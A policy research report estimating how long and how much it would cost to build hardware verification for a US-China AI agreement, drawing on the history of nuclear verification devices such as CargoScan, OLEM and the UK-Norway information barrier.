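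The examiner would then have to check that the map matched the declared design, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. No known method can prove that two chips are identical either, so a clean result for one doesn't guarantee that the next is clean.

Random sampling works better against cheating that requires many rigged chips than against cheating that requires only one. Suppose inspectors destroy 100 randomly chosen chips from a batch of 10,000 and can recognise any rigged ones among them. If a cheat has to rig 500 chips to hide a training run, the chance that the inspectors miss them all is below 1%. But if a single rigged chip is enough to steal secrets from the whole cluster, they will miss it 99% of the time. The test would also destroy about $4 million of hardware, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $33,000–42,000 for a recent NVIDIA chip.

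Inspectors could instead watch the chips being designed and made. But this could expose trade secrets that help NVIDIA and TSMC stay ahead of competitors, and their governments would see any leak as a security risk.

Examiners can reliably image older chips with a single layer and much larger circuits. These chips are too slow to train AI models, but they may be fast enough to compare two results or control a data link. If they handled those tasks, the two sides would not both have to trust the AI chip.

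Retrofit devices take this approach, which puts them between the UK-Norway barrier and an AI chip in difficulty. A basic network tap only has to copy and record traffic. Participants in the workshop that Cankaya describes thought small demonstrations made from off-the-shelf parts could be close to representative of treaty equipment. Of the two kinds of part they compared, smartNICs (network cards with their own processors) are easier to use in experiments, while FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture) have better security properties.

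Even an FPGA may be too complicated for both sides to examine completely. They could reduce the risk of tampering by choosing an old model, buying it from randomly selected suppliers and loading a circuit that both have reviewed. A cheater would then have to tamper with the part before knowing who would buy it or what it would be used for.

This advantage shrinks on the busiest links. A tap that keeps up with traffic between AI chips needs much faster electronics, and Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to require redesigned hardware next to the chip. Developing such a tap would involve some of the same delays as adding an on-chip feature.

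### A target that changes every year

Plutonium-239 emits gamma rays at the same energies today as it did aboard the *Slava* in 1989. Because such properties don't change, engineers had to solve the physics of the INF neutron detector only once, and inspectors could keep using it for almost three decades under later treaties.

AI hardware changes much faster. Hopper chips appeared in late 2022, Blackwell in late 2024 and an upgraded Blackwell in mid-2025. The upgrade made up most of NVIDIA's sales by the end of that year, and in autumn 2026 Epoch AI reported that NVIDIA had started shipping the next generation, Rubin. Richter put the minimum time for designing, testing and approving custom IAEA equipment at four to five years. At that pace, a device begun for Hopper in late 2022 would be ready between late 2026 and late 2027, after NVIDIA had started shipping three newer products.

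New GPU generations would cause more problems for some methods than for others. Kimpson's power monitor would probably need new reference recordings and tests for each generation. Re-execution adapts more easily, because the inspector can run the declared program on the same kind of chip, but the inspection site would have to keep buying new chips.

What the chips do is also changing. Reasoning models do much more of their computing while answering a question, so a model's capability now depends more on inference. A rule that restricts only training may then control less than intended.

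Even the unit of measurement can become outdated. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Suppose a treaty had frozen a country's raw computing power that year but let it replace old chips with new ones. If its chips improved at the same rate as the world's, the country could have run about 77% more agent work by the end of the year without breaking the limit.

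Negotiators can slow the hardware changes that verification devices have to keep up with. They could require the host to announce new chips a year before installing them, or allow only approved chip models in monitored buildings, though that would make the host wait for better hardware. It would also help to use measurements that need less updating as chips change, such as how much data leaves a building or whether a cluster is switched on.

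### Faster testers and faster attackers

AI tools have become good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser. It developed the attacks by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per version.

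The IAEA has had long waits for outside vulnerability assessments because specialists are scarce. AI tools can help by testing a device's software. If a test costs a few thousand dollars, engineers can run one after every change instead of finding a serious flaw at the end of development. AI tools will probably save less time on testing physical attacks, such as opening a case without leaving a mark, because someone still has to do the work in a laboratory.

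Attackers can use AI tools too, and joint approval gives them more time to do so. A browser company can release a fix as soon as it's ready, but a fix for a treaty device has to wait while both sides examine it. The host, who may want to defeat the device, would learn about the flaw by reading the fix. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on what to do until the fix is running, such as bringing in human inspectors. AI tools will probably shorten testing before approval but make maintenance afterwards more demanding, which is another reason to keep the software small.

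### Why the comparison may be too pessimistic

Many of the nuclear verification devices that took longest to develop went through years when no government wanted them enough to pay for them. If the US and Chinese governments both wanted AI verification, engineers would have much more money and far larger factories than the IAEA's suppliers ever had. They could also test their devices every day on ordinary workloads and published models, whereas British and American scientists needed security clearances and access to weapons plants to test theirs on real warheads.

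Cryptography is another advantage for AI verification. It lets a host commit to a huge activity record and later reveal only the few entries that inspectors pick, which has no equivalent for warheads. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that the internet already depends on this kind of mathematics.

Human inspection should also be easier. An inspector in a weapons plant might see the secret shape of a part, but someone walking through a data centre sees little besides the layout, the machines and the cables. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less.

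Fist estimates that about 10,000 inspections a year would give 90% confidence that the world's roughly 20 million AI chips are where they should be. This is ambitious but not absurd, since the IAEA carries out about 3,000 inspections a year. But if each inspection checked one chip at random, 10,000 of them would have a 90% chance of detecting a theft of about 4,600 chips and would probably miss a theft of 1,000.

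Some tools don't need new hardware or a treaty. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools and rated a shared database of public information as one of the best short-term candidates for AI. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. Fist thinks inspections combined with existing chip features might support a basic system within 12 months.

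### Why the comparison may be too optimistic

The nuclear devices that inspectors relied on mostly did simple jobs, such as counting neutrons or showing whether anyone had opened a box. Devices that had to measure a secret object and satisfy both sides were much less successful. The UK and Norway were allies, and their information barrier was simple enough to publish in full, yet after nine years it was still a research tool. Rivals would have to trust an on-chip feature even though neither could fully examine the chip.

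A verification feature on a commercial chip is also harder to trust when the chip's designer comes from the country being inspected. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Chinese inspectors would mostly be checking American-designed chips in American buildings, so a feature designed by NVIDIA would convince them only if they trusted NVIDIA. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei.

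The number of places to check could also grow. CargoScan had to monitor only one factory, and a uranium enrichment plant is hard to split into a hundred small ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* considers a future in which developers can train a model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and better algorithms need fewer chips. If that happens, a system designed for a few enormous sites will miss much of the AI development it is meant to monitor.

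AI also has no inspectorate. The IAEA already had the legal right to enter facilities when it developed most of its equipment, and could tell engineers what it needed. Krawec considers a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware much less feasible than the public database because no organisation has the power to demand one. Governments would have to create that organisation while engineers were still developing its devices.

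The reasons to expect AI verification to develop faster than nuclear verification are mostly about making and distributing hardware, while the reasons to expect it to be slower are mostly about trusting that hardware. Anyone estimating from the nuclear histories would therefore probably overestimate how long AI engineers need to build a device and underestimate how long rivals need to accept a complicated one. This favours retrofit devices that perform simple checks, because they can use commercial parts and existing factories without requiring either side to trust the other's AI chips.

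## Estimating how long AI hardware verification would take

An estimate needs a separate figure for each stage, because building a device and persuading rivals to accept it could take such different lengths of time. The table shows how many years each stage took in the past cases. Where no public source gives the date funding began, the years are counted from the nearest dated event.

| Case | Clock starts | To first working prototype | From prototype to first approved use | Total to first approved use | From first use to full deployment |
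|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment | Summit decision, December 1987 | Existing instrument | 0.7 from the decision | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| INF neutron detector | Treaty signed, December 1987 | 1.5 | Up to 0.5 | 1.5–2 | Not found |
| Field-verifiable passive seal | Requirements, June 2020 | Not found | Not found | About 2 (pilot use) | Not found |
| CORONA | Approval, February 1958 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | No fixed total |
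| CargoScan | Demonstration ordered, late 1986 | Not found | Not found | Over 3 | 0 (one site) |
| OLEM | Design analysis, 2011 | About 3 | About 1.3 | 4–5 | Not found |
| EOSS seal | Requirements, 1998 | Not found | Not found | 7 | Not found |
| Remotely monitored sealing array | Funding, 2009 | Not found | Not found | About 7 | Not found |
| NGSS cameras | Contract, late 2004 | Nearly 4 | About 4 (planned) | 8 (planned) | Over 10, unfinished |
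| VACOSS seal | First description, 1978 | Up to 3 | 9 or more | At least 12 | Not found |
| KENNEN | First study contracts, July 1964 | Not found | Not found | 12.5 | Not found |
| International Monitoring System | Project Vela, 1959 | About 36 | 5 | 41 | Over 25, unfinished |
| J-MOX monitors | 2012–2013 programme | Not found | Not reached | Over 12, unfinished | Not reached |
| Trilateral Initiative barrier | Project begins, September 1996 | Up to 6 | Abandoned | Abandoned after 6 | Not reached |
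| UK-Norway barrier | Work begins, 2007 | 5 (with plutonium) | Ended after 4 more | Ended after 9 | Not reached |
| US-UK warhead dismantlement | Joint work begins, October 2000 | 11 | Over 11, unfinished | Over 22, unfinished | Not reached |
| TRIS | First version, 2001 | Not found | About 22, unfinished | About 22, unfinished | Not reached |
| **Range** | | **1.5–36** | **0 to about 22, unfinished** | **0.7–41** | **0 to over 25, unfinished** |

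Public sources give too few dates to include the metal cap, the IAEA's review software or the Rokkasho monitors.

The median total is 8 years, if the five systems without approval count as taking longer than that. Leaving out those five would lower the median to about 6 years, an example of the bias towards finished projects.

### Which cases fit which route

A range of eight months to 41 years is too wide for planning. Comparing each route only with similar cases narrows it considerably.

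The closest cases to inspecting AI hardware with existing tools are the Joint Verification Experiment and the first months at Votkinsk. American inspectors started work at Votkinsk without the X-ray scanner, seven months after the two governments signed the INF Treaty. Nobody had to invent an instrument in either case, so rules, travel and preparing the site took most of the time.

Six cases are comparable to retrofit devices: the INF neutron detector, CargoScan, OLEM, the EOSS seal, the sealing array and the NGSS cameras. These used mostly familiar technology and had to work on premises that the host controlled. They took just over 5 years on average to reach approved use. The UK-Norway barrier is also relevant as a warning, because a network tap, like the barrier, reads secret data.

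No single case fits on-chip features. KENNEN is the best guide to how long the engineering might take, because it also depended on a component that nobody had yet made. TRIS and the UK-Norway barrier are better guides to how long rivals might take to trust the result.

The International Monitoring System's 41 years don't fit any of the routes, because they include basic research and long political waits.

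### A worked estimate for retrofit devices

Suppose the US and Chinese governments agree to fund a device that checks whether large declared data centres are running only declared inference. It consists of taps on the links to the outside world, a secure room for re-executing samples, and guards and cameras to protect the equipment. The clock starts when the money arrives and stops when the device is running at most of the largest declared sites. The figures below are this report's own calculation, in years:

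| Stage | Low | High | Basis for the low figure | Basis for the high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.5 | 3 | Sandia's three-month test bed, with time added for a harder task | OLEM, from design analysis to field trial |
| Adversarial testing | 1 | 3 | OLEM, from field trial to use | NGSS camera, from prototype to acceptance |
| Mutual approval | 0.5 | 3 | CargoScan's three months from agreed procedures to use, doubled | The 18-month review expected in the Trilateral Initiative, done twice |
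| Manufacture and installation | 0.5 | 3 | Commercial parts and a few large owners | The IAEA's plan to replace its cameras in 4–5 years, shortened because there are fewer owners |
| Total, one stage after another | 2.5 | 12 | | |

The prototype could be quick to build because much of the hardware is already on sale. Cankaya notes that manufacturers sell fibre splitters in volume and that stock exchanges use FPGA-based taps, which can handle 800 gigabits a second or more. But engineers still have to combine the parts into a secure system. Amodo's pilot covers one rack, and the gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* was still a schematic design in June 2026.

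Testing has to cover accidental faults as well as attacks. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* points out that a mismatch in the records could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flips a bit. If inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will collapse, but if they dismiss mismatches too easily, a cheater can pass off violations as faults.

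To be 95% confident that a site averages fewer than one false alarm a year, testers need about three site-years of operation without any. That would take three years at one site but three months at 12 sites, so the number of pilot sites could affect the schedule as much as the quality of the engineering.

Mutual approval is the least predictable stage. *A system overview* describes a design that needs no mutually trusted chips, but the two sides would still have to agree on the wiring, the optical parts and what the system may disclose.

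Governments would also need enough officials to do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that bureaucratic capacity may limit the new US-China dialogue on AI sooner than strategic mistrust does. Washington had not issued a statement to match Beijing's announcement of the talks. After a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that both delegations include technical experts. It also argues that the talks should stay a modest exchange of technical practices and not become arms control. If governments take that advice, the approval stage may not start for years.

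Installation should be faster than it was for the IAEA's cameras. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, companies build the largest sites on empty land and start operating them in under two years. Adding taps to a finished building is a much smaller job, although the operator may not want to interrupt its network. *A system overview* gives deployment within weeks or months as a design requirement, not a forecast.

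#### Which stages can overlap

Testers can attack drawings before a prototype exists. Each side's specialists can review the design while testing continues, and factories can make splitters and cabinets before the final approval. But a field trial needs a working device, and the final review needs a design that engineers have stopped changing. Suppose half of each later stage overlaps with the stage before it:

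total = prototype + ½ × (testing + approval + manufacture and installation)

The low figures give 0.5 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 years, and the high figures give 3 + ½ × 9 = 7.5 years. The midpoint is 4.5 years, and first approved use would come after about 3.6 years.

The guess of 3.6 years to first approved use is faster than the six similar cases, which averaged 5.3 years, so it needs the reference-class correction for optimism. If the guess has a reliability of 0.25, the corrected estimate is 4.9 years to first approved use and nearly 6 to full installation. This correction may be too large, since AI engineers have better parts and much larger factories than the IAEA's suppliers had. A reasonable central estimate is about 5 years to installation at most large sites, though 2 or 8 years wouldn't be surprising.

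There is also a real chance that the two sides never approve the device. Four of the 17 systems in the table produced no approved device despite years of work, which suggests a failure rate of about one in four. J-MOX is still waiting for its building. A signed agreement would make failure less likely, because none of the four had a treaty that required the device. But all four had to measure secret objects, as a tap does, so the risk is probably still substantial.

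### Inspection and on-chip features

Inspection could probably begin at the main declared sites 6 to 18 months after an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that inspectors with access could start counting chips and setting up security cameras immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates physical inspection as deployable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor chips continuously. Six months is close to the seven months at Votkinsk, and 18 months allows for recruiting inspectors and covering many more sites.

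Early inspections could confirm how many chips a site has and whether they are switched off. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort if monitoring leaves doubt, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

They expect that as dangerous AI needs fewer chips, hidden sites will be the first part of the problem to become unmanageable. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has located facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but ownership may not reveal where the chips are.

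Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports a more optimistic estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the US and China could find 98.5% of existing chips by working together. The remaining 1.5% would still be about 300,000 chips. Inspection is therefore the quickest method, but delay makes it harder because factories keep making chips that nobody tracks.

On-chip features would probably take about 5 to 12 years to cover most of the world's AI computing power:

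| Stage | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Design and hardening | 1.5 | 4 |
| Mutual approval | 1 | 4 |
| Production and spread through the chip stock | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 4.5 | 12 |

The design figures and the upper production figure come from an estimate by Aarne and colleagues, which *Hardware-Level Governance* repeats. The lower production figure is Tim Fist's two-year minimum. The approval figures are a guess, with a longer range than for retrofit devices because neither side can fully examine a finished chip. Overlapping the stages would also be riskier with chips. If examiners reject a network tap after production has started, technicians can replace it, but a flaw in a chip's circuits could mean making millions of new chips.

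Existing features such as location checks could support human inspections much sooner, perhaps during the first year.

### How published forecasts compare

Most published forecasts look shorter than these estimates, mainly because they stop at an earlier stage. For example, Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China deal, would take 1–2 years to have ready. The project's *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

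In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. This is a fair criticism of Plan A as a forecast of a treaty, but the 1–2 year estimate could still be right for the engineering.

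| Source | What would be ready | Time | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, on Plan A | Technology to monitor licensed data centres | 1–2 years | The US and China have a deal |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | One retrofit design, after testing | Under 2 years | Strong political will |
| Janet Egan, to the Center for Humane Technology | Protection against a determined attacker | "Well over a year" | More engineers work on it |
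| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Verifiable rules on data-centre computing | 5 years | Serious effort throughout |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | On-chip metering in wide use | 5.5–8 years | Leading chip companies do the work |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Devices useful between states | 2 years to never | Experts disagree |

*Mechanisms*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), forecasts how long it would take to design and test a secure processor and its enclosure, but not to install them or get a rival's approval. In the worked estimate, building and testing a prototype takes 1 to 4.5 years if the stages overlap, so MIRI's figure is optimistic but plausible. *Mechanisms* dates from November 2024, and two years later the field is still working on small pilots. That doesn't refute the forecast, because no government has made the effort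 it assumes.

The Oxford group's five-year estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* matches this report's central estimate. The group deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that AI could be trained efficiently at many small sites, that algorithms would improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work.

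An agreement that covered only large commercial sites could therefore need less time. The two figures match, which is mildly reassuring, but both rest partly on judgement.

Egan's "well over a year" refers only to hardening, which is part of adversarial testing. This suggests that the whole stage could take as little as one year only if everything went well.

Daley warns that developing verification technology for AI can't take decades, as it did for the test ban, but doesn't predict when the technology will be ready. Daley recommends short cycles of testing that begin with parallel national or unofficial exercises. The worked estimate supports that advice, because doing every step in sequence could take 12 years. Daley also warns that opponents of an agreement can keep raising the standard of proof, so even a working device may never count as finished.

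### How much time AI-assisted engineering could save

The nuclear programmes had no AI tools, and today's tools are very good at software. The Institute for Progress reports that the length of software tasks AI can do, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling roughly every seven months. If that continued through a two-year project, the tools could handle tasks about 11 times as long by the end as they could at the start.

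AI models are also getting better at research. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. The research organisation METR estimates that AI will automate over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. An AI verification programme started now could still be running that year.

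But writing software is only part of each stage. If a share s of the work is software or analysis, and AI makes that share k times faster, the stage's new length is:

new length = old length × (1 − s + s/k)

The next table applies this to the midpoints of the worked estimate, with k = 5. The shares are rough guesses.

| Stage | Software and analysis | Length without AI tools | Length with AI tools | What still takes time |
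|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 60% | 1.75 years | 0.9 years | Ordering, assembling and measuring hardware |
| Adversarial testing | 50% | 2 years | 1.2 years | Physical attacks and long trials |
| Mutual approval | 20% | 1.75 years | 1.5 years | Negotiation and political decisions |
| Manufacture and installation | 10% | 1.75 years | 1.6 years | Factories, shipping and site work |
| Total with overlap | | 4.5 years | 3 years | |

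AI tools could therefore save about a third of the time. Even if software and analysis took no time, the total would be about 2.7 years, so better coding tools alone can't save much more.

Fabrication is the clearest limit on how much AI could speed up the development of on-chip features. AI could help engineers design and check a circuit much faster, but a factory would still have to make the chips, and companies would have to install them. If AI halved the design stage in the on-chip estimate, the total would fall only from 4.5–12 years to about 3.8–10 years.

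Approval could speed up more than the table suggests if engineers keep the device simple. Cankaya wants taps whose logic is simple enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design does what its specification says. An AI could write the proof, and each government could check it with its own software, without having to trust the AI. The proof wouldn't show that the device in the rack matches the design, so inspectors would still have to examine the hardware.

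AI tools also can't decide what a government is willing to reveal. More programmers wouldn't have ended the CargoScan dispute any sooner.

### What should change the estimate

Some events would justify a shorter estimate for retrofit devices:

- A pilot correctly checks real workloads on hundreds of chips while an independent red team tries to fool it. This would complete most of the prototype stage and some of the testing, saving perhaps two years.
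- Two AI companies use the equipment to check each other. Fist suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could try this in a shared data centre. They would build up site-years of testing before any treaty, though under less hostile conditions.
- The US government adopts the Institute for Progress's proposals for shared hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre. Engineers could then test whole systems instead of separate parts.
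- American and Chinese officials agree in writing on one claim to verify and exactly what the device may disclose. This would be the strongest sign that approval could take months instead of years.

Other events should lengthen it:

- Negotiators decide that they need taps on the copper cables inside racks. Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before manufacture could begin, and the companies that make the switches or signal-boosting chips would have to cooperate.
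- A red team finds a flaw that engineers can fix only with new hardware. Much of the testing and approval would then have to start again.
- Developers learn to train dangerous models efficiently at many small sites. Installation would take longer, and inspectors would have more trouble finding the sites in the first place.
- Either government refuses to let the other's experts examine or test the equipment. The prototype might still arrive on time, but the estimate for approved use should then be "unknown", as it would have been for the UK-Norway barrier.

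A successful laboratory demonstration on a single rack should barely change the estimate, because it already assumes that engineers can get that far quickly.

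## What past programmes cost and what AI verification would need

Public records of past verification programmes include even less information about costs than about dates. No case has separate figures for developing, building and running its system. The available figures are still useful for judging the scale of AI verification costs, once they are all converted to the same year's prices.

### Past costs in 2026 dollars

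The conversion multiplies each figure by the rise in US consumer prices since the original year:

cost in 2026 dollars = original cost × (2026 price index ÷ original year's price index)

The index averaged 29.1 in 1959 and will average roughly 330 in 2026. The $18 million a year that Berkner's panel outlined for American seismology in 1959 is therefore about $200 million a year in 2026 dollars (18 × 330 ÷ 29.1).

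| Type of cost | Programme | Original figure | Multiplier | 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Project Vela, seismology | $18 million a year (1959) | 11.3 | $200 million a year |
| Development | US research on cooperative verification | $165 million (1990) | 2.5 | $420 million a year |
| Development | UK arms-control verification research | £2.1–2.2 million a year (2010–12) | 1.5 | $5 million a year |
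| Development | NNSA arms-control verification research | $70.3 million (2017–22) | 1.1–1.3 | $87 million, or $14 million a year |
| Whole programme | CORONA | $850 million (1958–72) | 10.5 | $9 billion |
| Construction | Preparing one US warhead plant for inspectors | $2.5–12 million (1997) | 2.1 | $5–25 million |
| Operation | One routine inspection at such a plant | $120,000–200,000 (1997) | 2.1 | $250,000–410,000 |
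| Operation | Permanent inspectors at such a plant | $5.5 million a year (1997) | 2.1 | $11 million a year |
| Operation | CTBTO, whole organisation | $139.3 million (2026) | 1 | $139 million a year |

The table assumes CORONA's cost is in 1965 dollars, from the middle of the programme. Assuming 1958 dollars would give $9.7 billion, and 1972 dollars would give $6.7 billion. The British figure assumes an exchange rate of $1.60 to the pound. Consumer prices have risen faster than prices in the economy as a whole, so a broader index would lower the Vela figure by about a quarter.

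The biggest gap is in development costs. No public figure exists for developing any of the six systems most like a retrofit device for a data centre, such as CargoScan and OLEM, or for developing the Trilateral Initiative's information barrier or the British-Norwegian one. The costs of building the International Monitoring System and installing the IAEA's new cameras are also missing.

Development spending mostly reflected how much governments wanted the technology at the time. American spending peaked in 1990, when the United States and the Soviet Union were signing arms-control treaties. Even excluding nuclear-test monitoring, that year's spending was more than 15 times NNSA's recent average, though the two spending categories may not match exactly.

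### Fifty people and a few million dollars

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, Institute for Progress, 2026) estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and calls that count optimistic. Milton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* counts about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than a dozen projects, of which fewer than three have more than five full-time staff. Milton, who runs Amodo and is asking the British government to fund this kind of work, has an interest in the field looking neglected. But the two estimates are compatible if most of the 50 work on verification part-time.

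Milton also estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million (about $20 million) on this research, and perhaps only £5–10 million. The best-documented part is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), a grant round that recommended $4.1 million for devices that could prove compliance while protecting private data. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was to give $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The largest amounts were to go to the company Earendil, with $1.34 million for two projects, and Amodo, with $1.23 million. Universities were to get about $1 million. The fund warned that some of the grants might not go ahead.

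Private investors have now put in a larger sum. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that Lucid, which has 15 staff, closed a $13 million funding round on 4 November. That matches the top of Milton's lower estimate for everything the field had spent. Only part of the money will pay for a verification cluster and first deployments. The rest will go on product development, sales and work for existing clients. Lucid's product is a cryptographic receipt that shows a customer which model ran and where. The receipt covers only chips that the owner has enrolled, so it can't reveal a secret cluster.

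Much larger sums go to related work. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a British public research programme, has nearly £50 million for helping AI agents coordinate securely. Some of its results might be useful to inspectors, but it is not a treaty verification programme.

### What the Institute for Progress proposed

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended five ways for the US government to speed up the technology:

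- A public-private AI Verification Consortium would decide which claims to verify and by when, and give grants to technical teams. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would lead it jointly with industry.
- Shared testbeds would let engineers tamper with real hardware and break it. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-scale system over $3 million, and an ideal cluster perhaps tens of millions. AI companies would lend or donate much of this equipment.
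- Prizes would reward solutions to well-defined problems, such as recognising workloads from power readings. In a bigger contest, each team would run a small cluster under a mock agreement, and could win money by cheating undetected or by proving that another team had cheated.
- A pilot data centre would show whether all the parts work together at an acceptable cost.
- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund complete prototypes in a programme modelled on Project Vela, while the National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science.

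None of the five appears to have received funding by early December 2026. The report doesn't estimate their total cost. It recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, but that is for all the centre's work.

The contest is probably the most valuable idea here for its cost. Inspectors missed nearly all the cheating in the American field test of 1967, and a prize would give people a reason to try their hardest to cheat before a government does. Funders could also use the number of successful attacks to decide whether a design deserves more money.

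The institute argues that philanthropy alone could fund the consortium, but that leading AI companies might cooperate closely only if the government took the lead. The government would also know which claims its negotiators needed to verify, information that NNSA's engineers lacked for decades.

### What 10,000 inspections would take

Tim Fist's estimate of about 10,000 inspections a year, given in the interview with the Center for Humane Technology, is a little over three times the IAEA's roughly 3,000. Suppose each inspection is a separate visit that takes two inspectors a working week, including travel and writing the report. If inspectors work 44 weeks a year, the inspectorate would need:

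10,000 × 2 ÷ 44 = about 455 inspectors

With two support staff for each inspector, the total would be about 1,360 people. The CTBTO's budget is about $430,000 per staff member, including equipment and contracts. At that rate, the inspectorate would cost about $580 million a year, or $58,000 per visit. Using the 1997 estimate for warhead plants instead would give $2.5–4.1 billion, but inspectors in a data centre wouldn't need protection from explosives and plutonium, and they would see fewer secrets.

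The estimate changes a lot if an inspection means checking one chip, because an inspector can check many chips on one visit to a data centre. At 100 chips per visit, 10,000 checks would take 100 visits, which five inspectors could make. Making 10,000 visits would allow a million checks, which would give a 90% chance of noticing if as few as 46 of the world's 20 million chips were missing.

That calculation assumes that inspectors pick chips at random worldwide, but in practice they would pick buildings first. If all the missing chips came from one building, inspectors could easily miss it in 100 visits. Staffing therefore depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips. Remote location checks could reduce the staffing needed by letting inspectors concentrate on chips that fail to respond or seem to be in the wrong place.

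### A budget for three levels of effort

The next table shows the cost of a retrofit system with taps on a data centre's outside links and a secure room for re-executing samples of work. Each staff member costs $400,000 a year, and racks cost $3 million. The other quantities are guesses.

| Item | Prototypes (2 years) | Adversarially tested pilot (3 years) | Deployment at 200 large sites |
|---|---|---|---|
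| Engineers and managers | 50 people: $40 million | 100 people: $120 million | 200 people for 3 years: $240 million |
| Independent red teams | None | 60 people: $72 million | In yearly costs |
| AI hardware | 4 racks: $12 million | One $50 million cluster and 11 single racks: $83 million | 2 racks per site: $1.2 billion |
| Taps, instruments and secure rooms | $8 million | 12 sites at $2 million: $24 million | 200 sites at $3 million: $600 million |
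| One-off total | $60 million | About $300 million | About $2 billion |
| Yearly cost afterwards | None | None | About $1.2 billion |

The yearly cost includes $580 million for the inspectorate, $450 million to replace equipment on a four-year cycle, and $200 million for maintenance and continued red-team attacks. The total is nearly nine times the CTBTO's budget. The 10,000 visits would also cover smaller sites that don't have the devices.

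Taps are a small part of the deployment cost. If a large site costs $10 billion, Cankaya's limit of 0.01% of the upfront cost allows $1 million for taps on its outside links. The secure rooms cost much more because they need their own AI chips. The budget allows two racks so that inspectors can re-execute work from two generations of chip. If every site had four generations, each might need four racks, which would add $1.2 billion across all the sites. An agreement to limit the number of chip models in each building could save more money than making taps cheaper.

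The deployment figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three. It leaves out on-chip features, the search for secret data centres, and any income companies lose while technicians work on their networks. The prototype figure is more reliable because most of it is salaries.

Milton suggests £10 million (about $13 million) for a British project. That would pay for 16 engineers for two years, roughly doubling the full-time workforce that Milton counts. It would leave nothing for racks, so the project would have to borrow hardware from a company or use a government computer.

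### Why a small share of AI spending may still go unpaid

Epoch AI's figure of nearly $1 trillion a year for AI chips and data centres works out at about $114 million an hour. At that rate, the industry spends the prototype budget in about half an hour, the pilot budget in under three hours and the one-off deployment budget in 18 hours. Running the whole system would cost about 0.12% of the industry's yearly spending.

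The small relative cost of AI verification shows that the money exists, but it doesn't show that those who have the money want to spend it on this. Britain's research on warhead verification also cost a tiny share of its nuclear weapons budget, and it never produced an approved device.

AI companies build data centres because they expect to earn money from them. But verification would benefit everyone, including competitors who paid nothing, so each company and government has a reason to wait for another to pay for it first. According to Fist, the leading AI companies have said they are worried but haven't made commitments on verification.

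Companies can give generously when a government asks and the work suits them. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes what firms including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic offered a US government science programme in October. The face value of these offers is eight times the pilot budget. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reported a five-year offer the same month, though nobody had yet agreed the terms.

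But gifts like these would help verification less than their size suggests. Nvidia's offer is for computing time through its cloud partners, and an engineer who rents a remote server can't splice its cables or try to open its case. Cloud credits also can't pay salaries. A few racks that engineers may damage would probably help this field more than a much larger sum in credits.

### When more money buys time

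Money saves the most time on work that can be done in parallel, and testing is the best example. Adding eleven pilot sites, at $5 million each for a rack and a secure room, would cut the false-alarm test from three years to three months. This would cost $55 million, or $20 million for each year saved. However, a single rack may produce fewer false alarms than a full data centre.

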